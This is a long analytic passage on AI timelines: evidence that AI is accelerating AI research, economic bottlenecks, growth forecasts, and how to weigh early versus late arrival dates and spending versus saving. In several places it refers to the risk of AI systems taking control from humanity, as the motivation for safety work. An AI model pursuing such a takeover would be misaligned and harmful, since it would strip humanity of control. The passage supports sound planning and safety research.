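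Cunningham and his co-authors were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen by only 20% without AI, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast.

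This is strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research substantially, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have accelerated less. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make its recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR might be underestimating the acceleration if some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

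The result doesn't show that *r* is above 1. A new tool can double the speed of research just once, but a self-sustaining loop requires each better model to raise the speed again. Anthropic's computing power also grew throughout the period, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of software. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

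Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled matters because the company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by then. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate, with a central figure just below two, and noted that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators.

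In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already passed the early warning threshold. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that the company had already met it. She works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment. She also calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The whole dispute about *r* is over whether the acceleration will compound.

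On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes the essay, questions his motives and notes that outsiders can't check the company's accompanying promise to delay its next model.

### Why a small slow part limits the whole

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous. If the other 10 days of work stay the same, the project will take 10 days. It will go ten times faster, not infinitely faster. Benson-Tilles's comparison of research to a computer program relied on the same limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole goes faster by a factor of:

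1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

The formula is one way to reconcile two very different numbers from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered the informal polls behind this figure very weak evidence. If AI did speed up 55% of the research process by a factor of 12, the whole process would go only twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time, the whole process would be only 2.2 times as fast.

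The same formula implies that automating the last parts of a project speeds it up the most. When 90% of the work is instantaneous, the project goes ten times faster; at 95% it goes 20 times faster, and at 99%, 100 times. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this gives companies a growing incentive to stop waiting for people. Anthropic reports that Claude's work sessions are idle about 80% of the time until someone responds. If nobody had to respond, the sessions could finish in a fifth of the time.

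Bottlenecks limit economies in a similar way. If AI instantly took over all the remote work, which accounts for 46% of American wages, and the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.54, or about 1.85. That would be an enormous change, but spread over 20 years it would add only about three percentage points a year to growth.

In models by the Stanford economist Charles Jones and several co-authors, people need many different goods and tasks that can't easily replace one another. As automation makes some of them very cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on the rest. A country with unlimited free software, for example, would still need houses, food and surgeons. Growth therefore depends increasingly on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

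The Yale economist William Nordhaus asked in 2015 whether economic data showed signs of an approaching singularity. He reasoned that if computers could replace most other inputs, productivity growth should accelerate and the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. Most of his tests pointed away from a singularity. Erdil cites him as someone who thinks transformative AI might still be more than 100 years away. But Nordhaus used data from before today's AI existed, so his tests provide little evidence about how such systems will affect the economy.

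People who expect faster change reply that AI may remove the bottlenecks too. The 1.85 figure holds only if AI never does any of the remaining work. If AI-designed robots later did half of it, output would rise by a factor of about 3.7, and if machines could do everything, the limit would disappear. The speed of change therefore depends largely on how quickly AI can move from the work it does well to the work that limits output.

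### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will take decades to change the world. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations adopting them. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that its effects will arrive gradually. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

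Electricity is the best precedent for this argument. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories gained little from electric motors for about 40 years. At first, owners replaced a single steam engine with a single large motor. Productivity rose quickly only after they put small motors on individual machines and rearranged their buildings, workers and procedures around the flow of production.

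Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Use has grown greatly since then, but a firm can give every employee a chatbot without changing how it works.

OpenAI's figures show how fast adoption can be in favourable conditions. Its median researcher went from modest use of coding agents to daily use in under eight months. But AI researchers can adopt these tools unusually easily, because they understand them, can fix software mistakes with little effort and rarely need a regulator's permission.

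Firms may also need to reorganise less than the comparison with electricity suggests. An AI system that can do a remote worker's whole job could use the same email, documents and video calls as the person it replaced. New firms could start with AI workers and compete with established ones that were slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for AI that helps with some tasks than for AGI that can do whole jobs.

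Regulation adds further delays, especially where mistakes can kill people. Before a hospital can let an AI system diagnose patients, it needs evidence of reliability beyond a good exam score, legal approval and someone to accept liability. Developers also learn more slowly in such fields, because they can't release an unsafe product and fix it later. Competition between firms and countries might speed up approval, but governments might also deliberately slow AI down.

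Physical experiments take time that no amount of thinking can entirely remove, but this delay would postpone rapid change, not necessarily make it gradual. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test in people. Instant design would reduce the total from 12 years to eight. But AI might design a hundred promising drugs at once, and with enough doctors and volunteers, the trials could all run in parallel. Patients would wait eight years for the first results and then see medicine change very quickly.

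Capital is the hardest obstacle to avoid, because the economy would need time to build robots, factories and power stations. Suppose machines could do all work, so that output depended only on how much capital existed. If capital were worth three years of output, people reinvested a quarter of output and 5% of capital wore out each year, the economy would grow by about 3.3% a year:

0.25 ÷ 3 − 0.05 ≈ 0.033

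Full automation would not then cause explosive growth. To reach 30% growth, people would have to reinvest about half of output, and each unit of capital would have to produce more than twice as much as before. Both are possible, since a factory that can run day and night without staff is worth far more than one that can't, but both would take time.

Erdil accepts that broad automation could lead to explosive growth, because computing power and data would grow along with research effort. AI researchers in a single data centre couldn't achieve that by themselves. But since he thinks broad automation has to come first, this feedback doesn't bring AGI any closer.

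### Forecasts of economic growth

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much AI will add to economic growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites forecasts ranging from an extra 0.1% to an extra 30% a year over the next decade.

Estimates for present or near-term AI already differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.06 percentage points to annual productivity growth over ten years, while Anthropic estimates 0.7 to 1.8 points from data on how people use Claude. According to *AI Economics* (2026), both estimates assume that AI affects roughly 18–20% of total wages. They differ mainly in how much AI speeds up tasks. Laboratory experiments find that it makes them 1.2 to 1.6 times faster, whereas Anthropic's usage data suggest 9 to 12 times.

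Amdahl's law shows that speed explains at most part of the gap. If AI made 19% of all work 1.4 times faster, productivity would rise by nearly 6%, or more than half a point a year over a decade. Acemoglu's estimate is much lower partly because he assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate only about a quarter of the affected tasks within ten years. A speed-up of 12 times would add about 1.9 points a year, and an infinite one only 2.1. Beyond a certain point, growth would rise much more if AI could do a larger share of the work than if it did the same tasks even faster.

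*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveys several groups, including economists, employees of AI companies and highly accurate forecasters. The median member of each group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with official medium-run forecasts of about 2%. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that in the survey's scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% by 2050 and the median AI expert 5.3%.

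An economy growing 5.3% a year doubles in about 13 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in less than three. Some economies have grown faster than 5.3% a year while catching up with richer ones, and people could follow the change as it happened. So even many AI experts expect economic change well short of a singularity after machines surpass people at most tasks.

The respondents may be too cautious. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* says the researchers suggested that people may have anchored their answers, and past growth rates are an obvious anchor. But forecasters have so far been more accurate about the economy than about benchmark scores, which gives these growth forecasts some credibility.

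Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes Anthropic economists' scenarios for the next four years, in which AI's effect ranges from something like the internet's to one without historical precedent. They think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. Fortune (2026) notes that even amazing models would have little economic effect if nobody used them.

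A singularity might come before broad economic growth. Most of the obstacles apply to technologies that millions of firms must adopt, but one government could use superintelligence to design weapons or break into rivals' computers while the average office remained unchanged. If that overturned the balance of power, smarter-than-human intelligence would be driving deep and unpredictable change long before the effects appeared in productivity statistics.

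Electricity took about 40 years to transform factories. If AGI arrived in 2030, the transition would last the necessary 16 years only if AI spread no more than two and a half times as fast as electricity did. That is plausible if AI remains near the human level, but much less so if a software-only singularity produces vast numbers of superhuman researchers, because they could also work on better robots, faster trials and easier adoption.

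For illustration, suppose the chance of a transition that long is 60% without a software-only singularity and 10% with one. The chance of a late arrival would then be 55% using Erdil's 10% estimate for such a singularity, and 30% using Davidson and Houlden's 60% estimate. The two estimates concern somewhat different events, and Erdil's would presumably be higher if he assumed AGI by 2030.

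## Which arrival dates a plan should be built for

Estimates of the chance of a late arrival range from about one in ten to more than two in three. People choosing careers or drafting laws have to act before forecasters settle that disagreement. The best date to plan for depends on both how likely it is and how much good a plan could do if that date turned out to be right.

### Probability and leverage

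Kokotajlo thinks AI is most likely to match top experts in the next presidential term, from 2029 to 2033, but he gives that term only a 35% chance. So a plan that works only if this happens in those years would probably fail. Ord warns in his essay for Forethought that acting as if AI were certain to arrive in that term would leave people exposed to an earlier arrival and waste the opportunities of a later one.

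A better rule uses leverage, which is how much one unit of effort changes the outcome if a given arrival date turns out to be the true one. To value a unit of effort, multiply its leverage for each date by the probability of that date, then add the results:

value of effort = Σ P(date) × leverage(date)

Suppose a year of someone's work would do three times as much good if AI arrived in the current term as it would if AI arrived later. Kokotajlo gives the current term a 28% chance and the next term, 2029–2033, a 35% chance, so the current term scores 0.28 × 3 = 0.84 and the next scores 0.35. The current term is the better target even though the next is more likely. The same rule can also favour late dates. Kokotajlo gives the period after January 2037 a 24% chance, so it would be a better target than the 2029–2033 term if a year of work would do only about one and a half times as much good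 with the later arrival.

Greater danger doesn't always give effort more leverage, because effort can't change the outcome if a catastrophe is certain or impossible. Suppose a project multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.5. A 50% chance of a good outcome would rise to 60%, but a 5% chance would rise only to about 7%, and a 95% chance only to about 97%.

People who agree on when the singularity is likely to arrive can still have good reasons to plan for different dates. Delaney explains in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely will probably expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrivals, and should concentrate on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain might consider an early arrival hopeless and do more good by preparing for a late one.

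### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that people should have broad timelines, which spread the probability over a wide range of years, rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons is that informed people disagree. To be confident in a narrow range, you would have to think that equally well-informed people whose estimates fall outside it are almost certainly wrong, even though in a dispute between equals the other person is closer to the truth about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, so no one person is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

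Many of these people have broad timelines themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their probability curves had the same shape and overlapped heavily. Ord thinks combining the three would be a reasonable approach. By March 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

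Disagreement among forecasters is a good reason to avoid a narrow range of dates, but it doesn't settle how much weight each forecaster deserves. A planner might trust Kokotajlo less because his dates have moved so often, or LEAP's experts less because they underestimated progress on benchmarks. Either adjustment would shift the distribution, which would probably still span decades.

Ord describes two mistakes people make when they hear how uncertain the date is. One is to believe whichever date they prefer. He compares a government minister who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano that experts give a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as usual because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

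The other mistake is to wait until the date becomes clear. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when governments will have time only for crude and hasty responses. Forecasts in 2026 give him some support, because they didn't settle as evidence came in. By the time Wiblin published a video about why many experts had moved their dates later, opinion was already moving back toward earlier dates. In the Redwood Research blog post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and warned that his guesses were unstable. Anyone who tied a plan to the latest estimate would have to rewrite it every few months.

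Ord instead suggests hedging by putting more effort into planning for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little.

He also wants some plans to suit a late arrival, which would happen in a very different world. If transformative AI came in 2028, the American president, the leading AI companies and the main technical methods would probably be the same as today. By 2035, a financial crash could have ruined those companies, and mass unemployment could have made strict regulation popular. American limits on chip exports might also have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry. People planning for that world should therefore be less willing to compromise their values to please those now in power, and more open to ideas that would fail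 in today's politics.

Slow projects keep most of their expected value despite the chance that transformative AI arrives before they pay off. Ord gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years, so a project that needs five years to pay off keeps 80% of its expected value. At the average hazard rate his forecast implies for the following years, a ten-year project keeps about 57%. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for an early arrival, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

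### Why early arrival might deserve most of the effort

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with Ord that timelines should be broad but replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Ord gave a 20% chance of transformative AI within the same five years, but transformative AI would probably come after AI research is automated, so the two forecasts are closer than they look.

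Greenblatt's main argument is that if AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will matter more. The danger is probably greater too. Useful plans are also easier to make, because less will have changed by then, and he expects people to reason better about a situation that feels close and concrete. Finally, he thinks work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AGI comes early.

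His point about planning is hard to dispute. A technical safety plan written ten years ago couldn't have been designed for large language models, because the transformer didn't yet exist. A plan written today for AGI in 2046 could be just as out of date by then. His point about danger is weaker, because extra danger increases leverage only while the outcome can still be changed.

Leverage also depends on how good the future would be if the work succeeded. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers the risk that AI systems take control from humanity. The benefit of work to prevent such a takeover is the amount it reduces the risk, multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated that value for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. Their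 figures are roughly the chance that a future without a takeover turns out about as well as it could.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both put the highest value on preventing an AI takeover if arrival comes in 2035. If it comes in 2027, they worry more that a handful of people would use AI to seize power. If it comes in 2045, they expect authoritarian governments, mainly China's, to have more influence over the future. On these figures, preventing an AI takeover is worth about 30–50% more in 2035 than in 2027, so work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk by that much more to do as much good as work aimed at 2035.

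MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well manage this. Donors probably can't, because new projects would struggle to use tens of billions of dollars well so quickly. The note therefore advises donors to aim closer to 2035. It favours still later dates for work that would improve a future without an AI takeover, such as preventing coups, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. Of the arguments against his view, Greenblatt is most sympathetic to this one. He doubts that such work should receive a large share of the effort, or that it has more leverage if arrival is late, but says he is very uncertain.

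The table is much less precise than it looks. MacAskill and Taylor describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses" and say that 2027 might easily have come out highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. They also shared arguments with each other, so their agreement about 2035 is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

Delaney weighs many of the same considerations and finds the case for planning for early arrival slightly stronger. He suggests planning for the date by which AI has roughly a 30% chance of having arrived. That date is about 2029 for Kokotajlo, about 2033 for Ord, and about 2045 for LEAP's experts. Since 2045 is nearly a late arrival, following Delaney's advice doesn't have to mean planning for the next few years. He calls the rule very simplistic, because in theory a planner should weigh every date.

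He also points out that people have studied the probability of each date far more than their influence over it. This gap already existed when Kokotajlo (2020) wrote, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, that he and his colleagues were very unsure which considerations mattered most or how they balanced out.

### A worked example

Suppose AGI will arrive either early or late, and *p* is the chance that it arrives early. Let *k* be the leverage of early-focused work in an early arrival, divided by the leverage of late-focused work in a late one. If each kind of work is useless in the other case, early-focused work is worth *p* × *k* and late-focused work is worth 1 − *p*. Early-focused work is better when:

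*k* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

With a 20% chance of early arrival, *k* must be more than 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With a 50% chance, any advantage in leverage is enough.

Now suppose some of the work transfers. If AGI comes late, early-focused work does half as much good as work designed for a late arrival. If AGI comes early, late-focused work does a fifth as much good as work designed for an early one. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the two kinds of work are worth:

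early-focused: 0.2*k* + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2*k* + 0.4

late-focused: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2*k* = 0.8 + 0.04*k*

Early-focused work is now better when 0.16*k* is more than 0.4, so *k* must be more than 2.5. The table gives the threshold for other probabilities.

| Chance of early arrival | *k* needed without transfer | *k* needed with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 3 | 1.9 |
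| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |

Transfer lowers the threshold here only because early-focused work transfers better. If both kinds kept half their value, *k* would still have to be more than 4 at a 20% chance of early arrival.

All the inputs are guesses, though some are better informed than others. The 20% matches Ord's forecast for the next five years, which draws on a large body of evidence, but nobody has measured *k*. The half and the fifth are numbers invented to represent Greenblatt's claim about transfer, and other numbers could reverse the result.

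Early-focused work might even do harm if AGI comes late. One reader objected to Greenblatt that Anthropic and other companies seem to justify building advanced AI by saying it could come soon and they should be at the forefront to make it safe. This pushes the technology forward. If, with a late arrival, early-focused work did half as much harm as late-focused work did good, *k* would have to be more than 7.5.

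The example also treats leverage as fixed, although it usually falls as more people join the same effort. The simple threshold can therefore help one more person choose where to work, but it would be a bad way to assign everyone. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people working on a problem adds the same benefit, that *k* is 2.5 when equal numbers work on early and late arrival, and that work on one doesn't help with the other. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the best division would put about 38% of people on early arrival and 62% on late arrival.

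In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord also wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible period, while individuals specialise. He accepts that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't abandon it because AI might arrive first.

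Delaney agrees that people inside AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all have the same timeline. Greenblatt's advice is for most people, or at least most skilled labour, so he and Ord disagree mainly about proportions.

### Whether current work is a hedge

Ord believes that people already working to make advanced AI go well hedge strongly against its early arrival. He suspects that some are betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it, but he admits that it is hard to know everything they are working on. Delaney says it would be interesting to analyse how much effort goes into each range of dates, which would help to show whether Ord is right.

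Michael Dickens disagrees with Ord about how well this community hedges. His *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) lists dangers that would remain even if developers solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They include malicious use, permanent mass unemployment and the mistreatment of AI systems whose welfare might matter. The usual response is to write a research agenda and fund people to work on it.

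Replying to Ord, Dickens argued that this response assumes AGI will come late. If it comes early, the research won't be finished, and he had seen practically no research reports on how to solve the problems in that case. He also thinks too many people work on alignment and too few on delaying AGI. The sooner AGI arrives, the less likely alignment research is to succeed in time. The best answer he has found for an early arrival is to pause AI development.

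Dickens is right that a hedge has to work in the case it is meant for. A five-year research programme offers little protection against AGI in two years, even if its founders started it because they feared AGI would come that soon. But a pause would have to work in the two-year case too, so governments would need to agree on one, and probably find a way to verify it, within that time. His claim about the missing research reports is also an impression from his own reading, without a systematic count.

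### What each mistake would cost

If people prepared for a late arrival and the singularity came early, they would have to rely on untested safeguards and hastily written laws. If AI systems or a small group then seized control, it might be impossible to correct the mistake. This is the best reason to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify.

The opposite mistake is usually easier to correct. If an early date passes without AGI, people can plan for later ones, which Delaney counts as a reason to plan for early arrival. But some losses would be permanent. Someone who abandons a doctorate for urgent work, or treats every year as the last one that matters, may be exhausted and poorly qualified when AGI arrives. A donor who has spent everything can't respond to what people learn later. Movements and institutions take years to grow, so nobody can make up for a late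 start by working harder at the end.

Governments can also make bad policy by rushing. Ord writes that White House officials considered the risk that chip export controls would push China to build its own chip industry, but were focused on shorter timelines. That risk will hardly matter if AGI arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2035 or later, the controls might have strengthened China instead of holding it back. Governments could limit such damage by giving emergency rules an expiry date, although even a temporary rule can prompt a competitor to start building factories.

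Planners can also give too much weight to how a mistake would feel. Ord notes that people dread spending years on a project only for AI to make it obsolete, but feeling like a "chump" doesn't mean the decision was wrong. If a five-year project has a 50% chance of coming too late but would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one, its expected value is still five times as high.

Forecasters who name a year can lose credibility. Ord writes that most people treat a named year as the point at which they may start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects this in 2027, because many media outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began, but he moved it to 2028 when the draft was nearly final, and changing the scenario would have meant a lot of rewriting.

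An early date may be worth publicising even when it is less likely than not, just as a mayor should warn a town about a 20% chance of an eruption. But if the date passes without AGI, the people who gave the warning may have less influence when AGI does approach.

Planning for a range of arrival dates is safer than planning for a single date. When a reader asked how to explain timelines to people who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That fits his own forecast, but LEAP's experts think AGI will probably take longer.

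## Whether to spend effort now or save it for later

A donor who expects the singularity around 2050 can pay for preparations now, or invest her money and pay for them in the 2040s. A researcher faces a similar choice about which problem to work on first. Waiting lets both of them learn more before they commit. But the singularity may come while they wait, and some preparations take too long to finish in the last few years before it.

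### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most work on the risks of advanced AI comes too early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that people will know more about the problem later and will have more to spend on it if they save now. He compares early work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They couldn't have done anything useful, and he thinks founding an academic field to have experts ready would have been just as silly. He says people should start building a field only when they will need it in about the time it takes to build.

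Hanson would make an exception if AI were likely to arrive suddenly and nobody could influence it afterwards. People would then have to act beforehand without knowing the date. Even if the expected wait were two centuries, there would be a half-percent chance of AI arriving next year, and he grants that this might justify some work now. But he considers a sudden arrival unlikely, because most innovation comes from many small improvements. The performance of the best locomotives, for instance, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. If AI improves in the same way, people should see problems while they can still fix them.

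In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson adds that people have usually learned to control a technology by seeing in detail how it does concrete tasks. Money invested now could pay for far more analysis once those details are known.

Hanson's argument is weaker now than in 2019, when he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. If AGI comes in 2046, then by his own test people should already be building any field that takes twenty years to develop. Researchers can also now study real failures, because AI systems that do concrete tasks exist. And gradual progress doesn't guarantee that people will notice how little time they have left, as the surveyed researchers' 28-year error about mathematics suggests. His argument is still strong against designing safeguards today for the systems of the 2040s.

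Investment returns provide a separate reason to wait. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, has studied "patient philanthropy", which means investing money to give away more much later. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 growing at 5% a year to $17 million after 200 years. But a donor preparing for a singularity in 2046 has only twenty years, in which $1,000 would grow to about $2,650.

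Waiting can also be worthwhile because other donors are impatient. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) models two funders who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest version, the patient funder spends nothing at first. The impatient one pays for all the early work, and the patient one takes over later. Similarly, if donors who expect AGI by 2030 spend heavily now, a donor who expects it in 2050 might do more good by keeping her money until theirs has run out.

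Recipients can save too, though. *two arguments against patient philanthropy* describes a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people, who invest it at 7% a year. After a century they have $8.68 trillion, the same amount the donor would have had if she had invested it herself at that rate. So a donor who keeps the money needs a reason to think she will time the spending better than the recipients would. If she trusts a research institute, for example, she could endow it now and let its staff decide when to spend.

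### The case for starting now

Toby Ord considered the reasons for working now and for waiting in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). His main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then discover that regulation mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

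But Ord argued that some kinds of work do more good the earlier they happen. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, correcting that now will prevent more wasted effort than correcting it in ten years. Someone who learns a skill early can use it for longer. Early work can also lead others to do more work later. Ord guessed that an hour spent persuading people to join a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work, because some of the recruits would recruit others. This growth slows once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or cause it to collapse.

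Some work also has to happen in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and a research problem may have just as many stages. Ord was least certain about this argument because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. Basic research can take much longer, as with the 37-year search for a general remedy for catastrophic forgetting in neural networks.

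In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, improving skills and institutions, and attracting people, then doing more research on specific risks. Experts at the time put the median date for human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, which was 25 to 35 years away. The LEAP experts' conditional median is 2050, now 24 years away, so Ord's advice still roughly fits someone who accepts that date. It fits Ord less well, since his median for transformative AI is now 2038.

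He also made exceptions for early research that serves one of these other purposes. A few specific studies might show whether a risk is real, or give a new field enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers. A movement that never produced anything concrete would also struggle to keep its members and donors.

### Cotton-Barratt's model

Ord's reasoning works best when people know roughly how long they have. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out to him that uncertainty about the date favours doing more direct research now, because if the singularity arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and each will have mattered more. Greenblatt gives the same reason for focusing on early arrival.

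An extra year of work is worth more when less has already been done, and how much more depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumes that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. It might take 100 years of one researcher's work, or 1,000, or 10,000. Under that assumption, each tenfold increase in total effort adds about the same chance of success, so an extra year of work is worth ten times as much after 100 years of work as after 1,000.

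He compares work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away ("later"). In his first model, the value of soon-work divided by the value of later-work is:

(*p*ₛ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ / *n*ₗ) × (*R*ₗ / *R*ₛ)

Here *p* is the probability of each arrival period, *n* is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and *R* is the total amount of work each problem will receive before anyone needs the answer. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their medians give:

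0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Soon-work was therefore about three times as valuable, although the researchers thought early arrival much less likely.

The first model assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. In the second, work attracts more work, so adding 1% to the total now keeps it 1% higher for good. The ratio then depends only on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done on each problem. The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on the later problem is then about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. So the best way to prepare early for a late arrival is often to bring in other people.

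The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimates and 153 with the highest. For two of its three inputs, the estimates came from only five people each, who hadn't discussed them.

The probabilities have also changed since 2015. LEAP's spring forecasts imply about a 31% chance of AGI before 2046 and a 49% chance between then and the end of the century, a ratio of 0.63. With the other inputs unchanged, soon-work would be 9.5 times as valuable as later-work in the first model and 1.9 times as valuable in the second. But early arrival is no longer so neglected. If people have done as much work on it as on late arrival, soon-work would be only 0.63 times as valuable in the second model, and later-work would again be more valuable.

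### A break-even rule for saving

A donor can use a simple rule to decide whether to save for another year. Let *r* be the return on her savings after inflation, *h* the hazard rate of the event she is preparing for, and *d* the yearly fall in how much good a given sum can do. If her savings become useless once the event happens, saving pays when:

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *d*) > 1

For small rates, this means that *r* must be greater than about *h* + *d*.

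Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years gives a hazard rate of 4.4%. LEAP's medians imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is thirteen years away:

*h* = 1 − 0.80^(1/13) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7% a year

The table shows the return that a donor would need with each hazard rate.

| Yearly fall in what money can do | Return needed, 4.4% hazard | Return needed, 1.7% hazard |
|---|---|---|
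| None | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| 7% | 12.5% | 9.4% |

If money earns a 5% return and keeps its full value for doing good, saving it is better than spending it now at both hazard rates, though only barely at the higher rate of 4.4%. If that value falls by 2% a year, saving is better only at the lower hazard rate. If it falls by 7% a year, saving isn't better at either rate.

*d* therefore matters at least as much as the date of the singularity, but it has been studied much less. *A simple case for patient philanthropy* acknowledges that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. *d* can even be negative, if people learn so much that money does more good each year.

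Whether to spend now or save also depends on other donors. Suppose each doubling of a field's total spending adds the same benefit, and that total grows by 20% a year. An extra dollar then does about 17% less good each year, so a small donor would need an annual return of more than 20% to justify saving. If AGI hadn't arrived by the late 2030s and disappointed donors had left, spending might shrink, and money saved today would be unusually valuable.

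The break-even rule covers one more dollar, whereas a foundation has to decide how much of its whole fund to spend. Trammell gives the standard formula for someone who alone controls a fund. The share to spend each year is:

(*r*γ − *r* + δ) / γ

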